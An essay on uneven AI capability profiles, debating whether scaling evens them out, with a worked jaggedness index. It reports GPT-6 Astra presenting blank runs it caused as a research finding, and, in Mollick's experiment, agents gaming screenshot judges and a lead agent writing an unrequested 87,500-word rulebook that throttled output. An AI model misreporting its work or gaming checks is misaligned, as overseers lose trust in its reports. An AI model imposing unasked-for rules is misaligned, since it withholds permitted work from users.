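# Whether the uneven skills of AI models even out as the models scale

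## What an uneven capability profile is, and why it matters for counting AI workers

AI models are much better at some skills than others. Frontier models, the most capable available at a given date, can solve mathematics problems that very few people could attempt, yet fall short on office work that a competent new employee could do. Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness. It matters for forecasts of how much work AI will do, because some of them treat each running copy of a model as a person.

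GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026, shows both extremes. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, part of a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch's staff also tested six models, including GPT-6 Astra, on 11 tasks from their own work. The tasks covered five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and the design of experiments. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new hire would get, and had one attempt per task with no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) puts GPT-6 Astra's average at 65% of the points on which Epoch would judge an employee, level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at the top of the group. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other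 AI models. It set the limit on their output length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported those blanks as a key finding about what the models could do.

The two percentages are on different scales, and 65% may overstate the model's ability, since Hong and colleagues suspect that it earned many of its points on the easier items. The contrast is odd by human standards, because hardly anyone could do the mathematics, while Epoch's staff do the other work every week. Later models still have this problem. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on Epoch's tasks, and none met the standard for an employee.

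A capability profile is a model's level on each of a set of skills. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives an example with two skills. On Epoch's index of model ability, GPT-6 Astra scored 170 for mathematics, a record, and 164 for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. These scores compare models only with each other, whereas jaggedness is unevenness in a model's skills relative to the human pattern of skills.

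### Where the idea comes from

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that machines could outdo people at some demanding tasks yet struggle with ones that seem basic, and that high-level reasoning took little computation compared with low-level perception. This is known as Moravec's paradox. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) connects it to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which handled complex language tasks after seeing a few examples but could not do simple arithmetic reliably. Six years later, another OpenAI model has come close to the maximum score on one of the hardest mathematics tests available, so a list of weak skills can go out of date quickly.

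Moravec's version came with a rule, that reasoning takes little computation and perception takes a lot, but the modern version has no rule that simple. In 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues studied how AI affected the productivity of knowledge workers. They found that the line between tasks AI could and could not do did not follow how hard people thought the tasks were, and they called that line the "jagged frontier". Mollick looks back on the term in *The Shape of AI*, published on One Useful Thing. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner describes the picture that goes with it. A smooth curve connects tasks that seem about equally difficult to us, and the limit of what AI can do weaves in and out around that curve, so that some of those tasks lie well inside the limit, some on it, and some beyond it. Toner credits the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with making the term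 popular, though Karpathy's own phrase was "jagged intelligence".

Models' weak spots have changed since then. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) tried Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest current models, and reported that its unevenness was harder to describe because it was no longer a matter of simple errors or invented facts. Mollick asked the model to rebuild a notoriously demanding literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was an accurate but joyless fifteen-week website with tests, and the next was a children's game. The model fixed each fault in minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out. Mollick is unsure whether to blame the model, a difference in taste or a vague request. That doubt seems fair, since dullness is harder to score than a wrong sum.

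### Measuring a model against people

People's skills are uneven too, even when averaged over a large group. Most adults recognise a friend's face at once but cannot multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads. Morris and colleagues therefore take the human pattern itself as the standard of smoothness. A model that was good at recognising faces and bad at long multiplication, to the same degree as people are, would count as smooth. A pocket calculator would count as extremely jagged. Jaggedness is thus a mismatch between a machine's skills and those of a chosen group of people, and its size depends on whether that group is a sample of all adults or of experts.

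Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare models. Benchmarks have known faults as guides to real work. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmark makers often include only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models specifically to score well on the benchmarks.

A benchmark also needs a human baseline to measure jaggedness. This is the measured score of a stated group of people on the same tasks. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the baseline for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small, unfamiliar games without instructions, comes from about 500 members of the public whom the testers did not select for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who finished it, so it excludes those who gave up.

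The model's side of the comparison can also depend on the test setup. GPT-6 Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own written notes, and 99.9% when the test software also preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. A capability profile could therefore show a weakness or a strength on this benchmark, depending on which score it used.

A benchmark is saturated when top models score so close to the maximum that it no longer shows progress. FrontierMath Tier 4 is saturated. A model twice as good at mathematics as GPT-6 Astra could score at most two points higher on it, so the model's strongest skill would seem to have stopped improving.

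### From hardware to workers

The copy-counting argument estimates the size of an AI workforce from how many copies of a model the available hardware can run at once. That number is the computation the chips deliver per second divided by the computation per second that one copy needs. Each copy then counts as one worker, or as several, since a copy needs no sleep and may write faster than a person can.

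If the hardware delivers *H* units of computation per second and each copy uses *h*, it can run *H/h* copies. If each copy does the work of *s* people, the workforce is *s × H/h*. Engineers can measure *H* and *h*, and better data would correct a mistake about either. The problem is *s*, because anyone who sets it at one, five or fifty is assuming that a copy can do a worker's whole job.

Suppose that it cannot. Take a job that fills ten hours, nine of them with tasks that a model does well and one with a task that it cannot do. Copies can finish the nine hours' worth as often as anyone likes, and the last hour still needs a person. A firm with 1,000 such people could spread them over ten times as many jobs and get the output of 10,000, and it would get the same 10,000 whether its hardware ran a hundred thousand copies or a million. That is an enormous gain, but the number of copies has dropped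 out of the answer. (It is also generous, because it assumes that nobody has to check the nine hours' worth. Hong and colleagues found that a person would still have to evaluate the models' output and fix the mistakes.)

Running more copies of a model does not make up for its weaknesses, because every copy has the same ones. A thousand human employees have different weaknesses, so at least one of them can probably do what the others can't. The exception is tasks where a copy occasionally succeeds and the results are easy to check. Running more copies improves reliability on those tasks.

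In One Useful Thing, Mollick describes how researchers used GPT-4.1, now several generations old, to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews, which are exhaustive surveys of the medical evidence on a question. The work took two days, compared with an estimated 12 or so work-years by the traditional method, and was more accurate than the human reviewers' work. But the system could not open supplementary files or email study authors for unpublished data. Those gaps caused less than 1% of the errors, but they were enough to keep a human expert in the process. The problem was arguably mostly a lack of access, since someone could have given the system an email account, as Epoch did in its tests. Lack of access is a less likely explanation for the failures at Epoch, because the models there had the accounts and files but fell short on judgment.

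Toner discusses the same assumption as the "drop-in remote worker", an AI system that can do everything a human remote worker does, so that an employer can slot it in without changing anything else. Toner treats the idea as a clear case of expecting jaggedness to go away. The copy-counting argument seems to expect this too, although a copy with uneven skills could still replace a worker if it were good enough at every task in the job, and it may be far better than that at some of them. Epoch's staff have seen a model become good enough at a single task. They dropped basic chart-making from their test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and they now partly automate that step. For whole jobs, they concluded that current models "cannot yet replace workers, at least not at Epoch".

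### Catching up and reaching human level

Whether a model's weak skills catch up with its strong ones and whether they reach human level are separate questions, though people often confuse them. Morris and colleagues give figures that show the difference, measured in standard deviations from the human average. (About two thirds of people usually score within one standard deviation of the average.) Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.99 above the average of an expert group on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below the human average on a set of visual puzzles. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, was 2.29 above on the mathematics and 0.47 above on the puzzles. Visual reasoning partly caught up with mathematics, as the gap between them fell from about 3.0 to about 1.8, and it also passed the human average. Two benchmarks give a limited profile, and the paper uses these numbers only to illustrate a method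 for condensing such scores into a single measure of spread, the jaggedness index.

Either change can happen without the other. A model that was equally bad at everything would have an even profile but be useless as a worker. Mollick describes a drawing by the writer Tomas Pueyo in which human ability stays roughly where it is while AI's grows on all sides, so that even the skill that remains the model's worst can end up better than any person's.

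Toner lists three ways the frontier could move: the weak skills catch up, all skills rise in parallel, or the strong skills pull away. For example, a model might have one skill two standard deviations above the human average and another one standard deviation below it, a gap of three. Some years later, the weak skill has climbed to half a standard deviation above average. If the strong skill is then at 2.5, the gap has shrunk to two and the weak skill is catching up. If it is at 3.5, the two have risen in parallel, and if it is at 5, the strong skill has pulled away and the profile is more jagged. Because the weak skill is at the same level in all three cases, whether a copy can do a job that calls for average ability in both skills has the same answer in each, and an index of jaggedness alone would not provide it.

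We also can't tell from a trend in the profile whether scaling caused it. Scaling means increasing a model's size, training data or computing power, and a clean test would train one kind of model at several scales without changing the method. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro don't provide that test because they are successive releases, and developers also change their training methods and choose new data between releases. OpenAI, for example, attributes GPT-6 Astra to work on pre-training (the first, broad stage of learning), reinforcement learning (training by reward) and alignment. Developers also target weaknesses deliberately. Mollick notes that mathematical ability improved rapidly once it had become an obvious barrier, and he uses the historian Thomas Hughes's term "reverse salient" for the one lagging part that holds back a whole system. If scaling improves weak skills, a forecaster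 can expect the remaining ones to improve without specific attention, whereas if the gains come from targeted work, each remaining weakness will last until a developer decides it is worth fixing.

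## Three views of where the profile is heading

Forecasters who agree about what current models can do often disagree about what will happen to the models' weak skills. Some expect the weak skills to catch up until models have roughly the same range of skills as a human worker. Others expect large gaps to last for years, even as all skills improve. Still others expect today's gaps to close and new ones to appear in harder work. A forecaster can hold parts of more than one of these views.

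### The profile evens out

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this view in "From GPT-4 to AGI", the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He compared OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, roughly to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary-school student, and GPT-4, from 2023, to a smart high-school student. If the trend continued, models would be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. He wrote that this forecast only required "believing in straight lines on a graph".

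The graph shows the growth of effective compute, which is the computation used to train a model multiplied by how much more efficiently newer algorithms use it. Using figures from Epoch, Aschenbrenner estimated that GPT-4's training took 3,000 to 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-2's, and he thought better algorithms had made that computation 10 to 100 times more effective. Together, these amount to an increase of between 30,000 and a million times, which he credited with raising models from the level of a preschooler to that of a high-school student. He expected another increase of about 100,000 times in the four years after GPT-4, and inferred that models would improve by about as much again, probably surpassing people with PhDs.

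Aschenbrenner accepted that GPT-4's skills were uneven. It was much better than a smart high-school student at some tasks and could not yet do others, and he called the comparison with children highly imperfect. But he thought most of the gaps had a few obvious causes. The model had no long-term memory, could barely use a computer, answered without working through the problem first, and could not spend a week on a problem. He called such models "hobbled", and compared GPT-4 to a clever new employee who had arrived five minutes ago and had read none of the company's documents. The lack of long-term memory holds back almost every kind of work, so developers who added it would improve many weak skills at once.

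Much of this has come true. Models now use computers and reason before they answer. Mollick (2026), in *What it feels like to work with Mythos*, reported that Anthropic's Claude 5 Fable worked for up to a dozen hours on specifications several pages long, and that it was better "across the board on every task". Aschenbrenner's view predicts exactly that, although an improvement in everything does not show that the weak skills improved more than the strong ones. The comparison with a new employee has done less well, since the models in Epoch's tests had a new hire's context and still fell short. (A new hire also gets a few months to learn the job.)

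Toner objects to the graph itself, which she calls the clearest example of someone expecting jaggedness to go away. She particularly dislikes the axis that runs from preschooler to researcher. Anyone who measures models in school years does seem to assume that their skills improve together, because a child who grows from preschool age to high-school age gets better at nearly everything. Without those school-based labels, the extrapolation is only that models will be much better on average in 2027 than in 2023, which few people would dispute.

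Aschenbrenner expected the process to end in a drop-in remote worker, which would join a company, message its colleagues and work alone for weeks on a project. He thought the earlier stages would matter less than they seem to, because a firm has to rebuild its processes around whatever a partial worker can't do, whereas a complete one can go straight into the job. Firms might still be adapting to the partial version when the complete one arrived, and much of the economic gain would then come suddenly. Toner accepts that something like a drop-in worker may exist at some point, but asks whether everything else will already have changed radically by then. In the meantime, she expects the advantage to go to organisations that quickly change how they work, including new ones with no old processes to protect.

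Even if a few weak skills survive all this, Aschenbrenner argues that developers only need a model that can do AI research, not every job. Millions of automated researchers could plausibly make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less, and would remove the remaining obstacles to automating everything else. This is the copy-counting argument applied to a single occupation, which makes it easier to believe, since the model only has to be good enough at that occupation's tasks. Toner says the people who argue this way might be right.

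In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) argues that no milestone that companies could reach in the lab would suddenly put everyone out of work. He says his framework, which treats AI as a transformative but normal technology, holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI systems that improve themselves. That leaves the strongest form of Aschenbrenner's scenario open.

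A more specific difficulty with automated repair is that researchers, human or automated, need to tell whether a change to the model improved the weak skill. They can test mathematics on thousands of problems overnight, but to test advice about a company's strategy they have to wait for the results, and a million researchers would wait as long as ten. Research also draws on some of the skills that are still weak. For example, GPT-6 Astra reported its own blank answers as a finding during a research task.

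Another argument for an even profile doesn't depend on automated researchers. Developers earn money from customers, so they have a reason to fix any weakness that stops customers from paying for a task. In a 2026 post that traeai reproduces, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, says that revenue determines what the leading labs put into the data for reinforcement learning. If so, developers will train the skills that employers pay for, and it hardly matters whether a model also improves at things nobody would pay for. Karpathy (2026), in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, gives the example of GPT-4, which got better at chess, perhaps because its developers had added much more chess to the training data and not because its intelligence had improved smoothly everywhere. Developers could presumably improve a model's bookkeeping in the same way.

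Karpathy does not conclude that the profile will fill in. The same summary, which a model drafted and he read before posting it, offers a rough formula:

capability spike ≈ verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value

Because the terms multiply, a skill with an enormous market still scores low if nobody can check the answers or there is hardly any data, so demand alone might not be enough. The formula is an illustration, since nobody has measured the terms and they are not independent (money attracts attention, and attention produces data).

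### The profile stays uneven

A model has to be able to practise something to become very good at it. Karpathy's *Verifiability* gives three conditions for this. The model must be able to start each attempt from the same point, it must be able to make many attempts, and an automatic process must reward each one. A broken program with a set of tests meets all three, because the model can go back to the original program and try thousands of fixes, and the tests pass or fail without anyone reading the code. A business strategy meets none of them. A company can't rerun last year with a different strategy, so it gets only one attempt in that time, and its managers may never agree on whether the result came from the strategy or from luck.

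Automatic checks of this kind provide verifiable rewards, training signals that show whether an answer is right. Without them, a skill improves through weaker methods, such as imitating human examples, or by benefiting from other skills that the model did practise, though Karpathy adds "fingers crossed" to the latter. He expects mathematics, code and other puzzle-like tasks with correct answers to advance quickly, possibly beyond the best experts. He expects slower progress in creative and strategic work, and in tasks that combine knowledge of the world with common sense. The AI researcher Jason Wei starts from the same premise but is more optimistic. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, he looks forward to a world where AI solves anything that people can measure, and for that reason he expects a "jagged edge of intelligence".

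Karpathy's favourite illustration is a model that can reorganise a program of 100,000 lines but advises its user to walk to the car wash to get the car washed. MindStudio, which makes software for building AI agents, names the model as Claude Opus 4.7 and says the mistake happens because driving to a car wash is not a verifiable domain. That explanation looks wrong, since the car has to be at the car wash and the answer is therefore easy to check. A likelier cause is that no developer had thought to train models on such questions, a lack of what Karpathy's formula calls "training attention". The cause matters for forecasts because a developer can fix neglect within weeks of noticing it, while a skill that nobody knows how to check could stay weak for much longer.

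Toner, who works on AI policy at Georgetown University, gave her reasons for lasting unevenness in an October 2025 talk. She begins with verification too, with arranging a child's summer as one example. A parent has to combine day camps, week-long camps and sleepaway camps, read reviews, check accreditation and find out where the child's friends are going. None of this takes great intellect, but it would be hard to define the reward signal.

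She then asks whether a model can be given the context of a job. With software this is easy, because a code base is text. Toner contrasts this with the job of a colleague who manages grants through Georgetown's financial portals. Some of the guidance is out of date, so the colleague has to know which documents to ignore, whom to ask for an exception, and whether that person prefers a call or an email. The colleague also has to stay on good terms with these people so that they will help. Toner suspects that a system built to do this at Georgetown would have to be rebuilt for the next university. That would be a problem for the argument from customer demand, since each such system may have only one customer.

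Opponents are another source of unevenness. When a scientist uses a model for research, nobody is trying to make it fail. A model that deals with the public on the open web may face prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in material the model will read. In military work, a well-funded adversary looks for such weaknesses full-time. Toner accepts that models are getting harder to fool, but thinks industries differ greatly in how much fooling they can tolerate. The same model could therefore be usable in a laboratory and unusable in a bank. This reason has less to do with the capability profile than the others do, but a forecast that counts copies of a model as workers still has to account for it.

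Her last reason is the difference between cognitive and physical work. Many people now define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to do nearly all the cognitive tasks that people can do, and Toner points out that this definition already describes a very jagged system. The boundary between cognitive and physical work is also less clear than it looks. An event planner can do most of the job online but does it better after walking through the venue. Toner's husband, a chemist, used to work with a senior scientist who could, in theory, have given advice about his experiments over a video call, so the usual definition would count that advice as a cognitive task. But the advice came from 40 or 50 years of building equipment and finding out why it didn't quite work, and Toner finds it hard to imagine a system giving equally good advice without that experience. She makes a similar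 point about relationships. Models can already keep up a text conversation with one person, but running a video meeting of people with different goals, or earning a supplier's trust over several years, may come much later.

Toner grants that AI may get better than people at most or all things in the long run, and she thinks it could be very disruptive in the short run. She compares the process to hot and cold fluid mixing in a box. The whole box will predictably end up at one temperature, but for a long time hot and cold patches swirl side by side. She wants forecasters to pay attention to the order in which capabilities arrive, the time between them, and how far each one can be scaled up. Some tasks could be done at 100,000 times the current volume while AI still struggles to do others once.

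The most direct evidence against Toner's list concerns physical work. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's report that Claude Fable 5.2 is substantially better than earlier Claude models at controlling robots, even on tasks it was not explicitly trained for. Robots under its control solved a puzzle cube and unscrewed a bottle cap. On RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, it beat the other frontier models tested in the same setup and most of the AI systems built specifically for robots. These results also count against Karpathy's view, because the skill seems to have improved without practice. But unscrewing a cap does not show that a model would know why a home-made instrument doesn't work, and the quoted results do not include a human baseline.

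Verification may also be less of a barrier than it seems. Karpathy himself tells founders that many economically important fields may contain checkable structure that nobody has used yet. Someone could turn parts of the summer-camp problem into a training task by inventing thousands of families and scoring their schedules for clashes, cost and travel time. The score wouldn't measure whether the child had a good summer, but it would identify many bad plans. Skills may also extend beyond the tasks used in training. In his review of 2025, quoted in hsu.cy (2025), Karpathy wrote that models "spike" in the vicinity of checkable domains. Toner and Karpathy are right about the next several years if that vicinity is small, but Aschenbrenner's picture is closer if it includes most office work.

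The latest releases do not settle this. Mowshowitz reports that Fable 5.2 made large gains over Anthropic's earlier Opus 5.5 on some benchmarks and minimal gains on others. Opus 5.5 kept its lead on two benchmarks where a judge rates the finished work, which fits the view that models improve most on tasks whose answers can be verified. But Fable 5.2 made a large gain on the Remote Labor Index, a test built from freelance projects, which generally don't have a single correct answer.

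Narayanan holds a version of this view that depends less on what models can do. In an interview quoted in *AI Links, 7/18/2026* (Kling, 2026), he predicted that AI will do any task that people can specify precisely. He thinks people will keep the work in between, where part of the job is to find out what to do next, because of "unknown unknowns", the risks that nobody has thought of. That sounds more like a decision not to hand the work over than a claim that models would be bad at it, so his prediction could hold even if the profile became perfectly even.

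### The unevenness moves

Mollick's essays over a year and a half suggest a third possibility. In April 2025, in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, he called OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 a form of "Jagged AGI", meaning that they were superhuman in enough areas to change how people work, but so unreliable elsewhere that it often took an expert to know where they could help. In November 2026 he used the same term for Fable 5.2, but with a much stricter definition of AGI. A model now had to be as good as most human experts at most of the intellectual work that people do on a computer, and Mollick judged that Fable 5.2 almost was.

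The weaknesses he named also changed. In his December 2025 essay for One Useful Thing, he wrote that models could not permanently learn a new task from experience and still made things up occasionally. They did not read medical images well enough to replace doctors, and they agreed with people too readily to replace therapists. They also did badly at fairly simple visual puzzles and at running a vending machine. He thought jaggedness would remain a big part of AI, and that each time developers removed a bottleneck, other gaps would appear where people were needed.

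Eleven months later Mollick gave Fable 5.2 much more demanding tasks. He asked it to turn a small USB keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console. He could find no public instructions for doing this, but the model wrote six working games on the first try. He also asked for a business that would make at least $20,000 a year and take 20 minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas, read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments, and planned a service that would tell equipment sellers about public projects before they went out to bid. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students. He stopped the experiment before finding out whether the model could run the business, and doubted that it was ready to.

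This time Mollick found the model lacking in taste, in judgment and in noticing its own faults, and his longest project shows all three gaps. 凤凰网's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), a Chinese account of the essay, describes how he had Fable 5.2 direct teams of agents that built three-dimensional worlds in code. They made 328 in the first two days, but the quality varied and ideas recurred. Three teams had separately built a cyclone of circling animals, one with reindeer, one with manta rays and one with storks. So Mollick told the system to stop building new worlds and polish the ones it had.

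The agents turned this into an examination in which a new version of a world had to beat the old one on 12 test screenshots, in a blind vote by AI judges. The teams soon learned to improve whatever was visible in those screenshots. The lead agent banned the trick and wrote stricter rules, and by the next morning it had a rulebook of 84 sections that nobody had asked for. The agents added a rule for each new problem and never removed any. Twelve days later the rulebook had 204 sections and 87,500 words, a world needed about a day to pass all the checks, and output had dropped from hundreds of worlds a day to around a dozen. Mollick then had the model set up a team of outside consultants to review the process. Their report was too dense for him to read closely, but output rose back above 30 worlds a day with most of the quality checks still in place.

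Mollick pointed out that if creating a bureaucracy disqualified someone from general intelligence, many people would fail too. If jaggedness means a mismatch with the human pattern of skills, he has a point, and the rulebook should count for little. He criticized the model instead for missing all of these problems. It had critics and judges on almost every project that found and patched faults, but none of them checked whether the whole thing had become too long, too repetitive or no fun. The model also wrote a research paper for him, and it answered every criticism by adding another analysis until the paper reached 182 pages, although on a first reading Mollick thought it was better than he would expect from a second-year doctoral student. He wrote that a large part of expertise is knowing when your own work is not yet good enough.

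This weakness is probably not new. In 2024 no model could keep a two-week project going, so nobody could test whether it would stop adding rules when it should. The older problem with memory may also remain. Agents that can't learn permanently from experience have to write their lessons down and reread them each time, and the rulebook took up a large part of each agent's context window. A human team would have learned the useful rules and forgotten the rest.

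Someone on Aschenbrenner's side could reply that models are catching up if their weaknesses keep moving to harder work. A model that fails at restraint while managing 28 teams is much more capable than one that fails at simple visual puzzles, and Fable 5.2 quickly fixed the faults in the Auden website once Mollick had pointed them out. Perhaps developers only need to train models to find such faults themselves. Toner and Karpathy reply instead that the unevenness has not moved very far. Taste and judgment are hard to check, so anyone who explained the unevenness by verification in 2025 would have expected the remaining gaps to be there. The second and third views lead to different predictions about taste. If the unevenness moves, taste should improve over the next few releases and some other weakness should take its place. If it depends on what developers can check, taste should still be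 near the bottom of the profile in several years.

The evidence for the third view is also thin. It comes mostly from one experienced user, whose own vague instruction to "polish" started the trouble, and no human team tried the same project for comparison. Mowshowitz finds Opus 5.5 better than the newer Fable 5.2 at editing prose, which adds a little support from a different kind of work. Mollick seems less certain about the future than he was in December 2025. He now wonders "a bit anxiously" how long the phase he calls Jagged AGI will last.

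### What would decide between them

Some of the disagreement is about what to measure, since a weak skill can reach human level while falling further behind the model's stronger skills. The choice of skills matters as much. The weak skills on a list fixed in 2022 will probably look better every year, but there will always be weak skills on a list that researchers keep updating with whatever models still do badly. Benchmarks also favour skills that are easy to score, which are often easy to train as well. Karpathy said in his review of 2025 that he had lost trust in benchmarks.

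The views also differ on whether skills rise together. Aschenbrenner's view requires that they do, at least roughly. A general factor (a single statistical dimension behind most of the variation in models' scores) would support his view but not prove it, because the gaps between skills remain if the skills rise in parallel.

The cause of the improvement also matters. GPT-4's skill at chess may have come from a lot of extra data that developers supplied, whereas Fable 5.2's robot control apparently came without explicit training. Few developers have a reason to train the Georgetown colleague's skills or a way to check them, so those skills would probably improve only if robot control is the typical case.

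How quickly the weaknesses disappear may matter most, because Toner and Aschenbrenner could both be right about where the profile ends up. A weakness that lasts six months would barely change a forecast of how much work AI will do by 2035, but one that lasts ten years could decide it. Three of the weaknesses that people named early on have several years of test scores: solving new kinds of problem, spatial reasoning and staying coherent over long tasks. On long tasks, Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that a small amount of reinforcement learning might be enough to teach models to plan and correct their own errors. Taste and judgment are harder to track, because scores depend on the judges' own taste.

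## How the choice of measure decides whether the profile is narrowing

Gemini 3 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on both of the tests that Morris and colleagues use as their example, the mathematics competition and the visual puzzles. By their jaggedness index, the newer model's profile is much more even. When the same four scores are expressed as error rates, the two profiles are equally uneven. Anyone testing the rival views has to decide how to interpret this disagreement between the measures.

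### The jaggedness index

The first step is to express each of a model's scores in human standard deviations. If the model scores *x* on a task, and people average *μ* with a standard deviation of *σ*, then

z = (x − μ) / σ

A few skills may be so far beyond human ability that they would swamp everything else, so the second step clips the scores at a limit *C*, for which the paper suggests 3. Any z above *C* becomes *C*, and any z below −*C* becomes −*C*:

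z′ = max(−C, min(C, z))

The index *J* is the standard deviation of these clipped scores across the *N* tasks in the profile, where z̄′ is their average:

J = √[ Σ(z′ − z̄′)² / N ]

A *J* of 0 means a perfectly even profile, at any level, and *J* cannot exceed *C*. Morris and colleagues calculate the trend by subtracting the earlier model's *J* from the later one's, so a negative result means that the profile became more even.

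The mathematics test is AIME 2025, a 15-problem contest for strong high-school students, on which people average 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, which gives a z-score of (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99. The puzzles are ARC-AGI-1, on which people average 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41%, for a z-score of −1.02. The two z-scores average 0.49, and each lies 1.50 from that average, so *J* is 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro scored 14.25 on AIME and 75% on ARC-AGI-1, for z-scores of 2.29 and 0.47. These average 1.38 and give a *J* of 0.91, about 0.6 lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

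With only two tasks, *J* is half the gap between their scores. It becomes more useful with the ten or twenty skills of a full profile, but Morris and colleagues leave measuring real models to later research. One difficulty is that the mathematics baseline comes from people good enough to sit the contest, while the puzzle baseline comes from non-experts. Against ordinary adults, both models would probably be beyond the limit in mathematics, and then only the puzzle scores could change the index.

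The list of skills also affects the result. Morris and colleagues suggest listing cognitive abilities such as memory and reasoning, practical skills such as coding, or the tasks people actually use models for. Lists of practical skills can be very long (one American database has 232 work activities, and a European one has about 14,000 skills). *J* gives every entry the same weight. Suppose a model has a z of 2 in programming and −1 in planning, so *J* is 1.5. If someone splits programming into five entries, each with a z of 2, *J* drops to about 1.1 even though the model hasn't changed.

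### Ceilings and clipping

A perfect score on AIME is 15, which is a z of only 2.50. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already at 1.99, so its successor could gain at most half a standard deviation in mathematics, compared with about 2.6 on the puzzles. Once Gemini 3 Pro had reached 0.47 on the puzzles, *J* could not have been higher than about 1.01, so at least 0.49 of its fall did not depend on the new model's mathematics score. Even a model with perfect scores on both tests would have a *J* of 0.47, which would come from differences in how people scored on the two tests, since the model would have made no mistakes.

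Clipping has the same effect by design. A model with one skill at a z of 4 and another at 9 gets 3 for both, so its *J* is 0. Clipping can also reverse a trend. If a strong skill rises from 3 to 8 while a weak one rises from 1 to 2, the gap between them triples, but *J* falls from 1 to 0.5. Strong skills pulling away is one of the three movements on Toner's list, and a clipped index can't show it once those skills pass the limit. Morris and colleagues call the limit somewhat arbitrary and suggest either tying it to a human percentile, such as the 99th (a z of 2.3), or using a measure of spread that extreme values distort less.

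Ceilings are also common. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared the gap between the best and fifth-best models on each of 60 text benchmarks with the gap that sampling error could produce. By this measure, saturation was high or very high on 29 of them. Keeping the test questions private did not seem to help, although only four of the benchmarks did so. The measure detects bunched scores at any level, so models may be stuck on a few of the 29 rather than have mastered them. Where models have reached the top, the error always makes the profile look narrower than it is, because strong skills reach their ceilings first and the weak ones then seem to catch up.

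### Why a gap has no natural size

Comparing error rates gives a different result for the two Gemini models. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 12% of the marks in mathematics and 59% on the puzzles, so its error rate was 4.9 times as high on the puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro missed 5% and 25%, a ratio of 5.0. Both error rates fell by a factor of about 2.4, so the two skills appear to have improved in parallel.

Neither reading is mistaken, and Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, explains how both are possible. To say how much a model has improved, we need an interval scale, on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. Benchmark scores don't form such a scale. A pupil who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than one who gets 4, but nobody would say 50%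 better. Which gains matter also depends on the task. For an autopilot, only the last fraction of a percent may matter, so the error rate is the natural measure. For scientific breakthroughs, moving from 0% to 5% may matter more than all later gains combined, because any success at all could be transformative.

Scores usually rank models correctly, but a ranking isn't enough to show that the profile is narrowing. That requires showing that the weak skill improved more than the strong one, and the two improved over different parts of the scale. The strong skill can therefore show the larger gain on a measure that stretches the top of the scale and the smaller gain on one that compresses it.

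Economists who study schools have had this problem for years. Bond and Lang (2012), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*, studied a reading gap that seems to widen between kindergarten and third grade. They tried other scales that kept every child in the same order. On some the gap did not widen, and on others it widened twice as much as on the published scale. Nielsen (2015), in *Achievement Gap Estimates and Deviations from Cardinal Comparability*, asked how wrong a scale would have to be to reverse such findings. In one survey, the true scale would have to differ from the published one by at least two standard deviations somewhere to reverse the reading gap itself. A difference of 0.15 standard deviations could be enough to reverse a change in the reading gap between richer and poorer pupils.

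These economists at least compared two groups on the same test, whereas comparing a model's mathematics with its visual reasoning also requires two different tests. So "Gemini is better at mathematics than at puzzles, relative to people" is a fairly safe claim. "Its lead in mathematics is shrinking" is more fragile, because rescaling the scores can reverse it unless the strong skill has stopped improving altogether. On a saturated test, every strong skill appears to have stopped improving.

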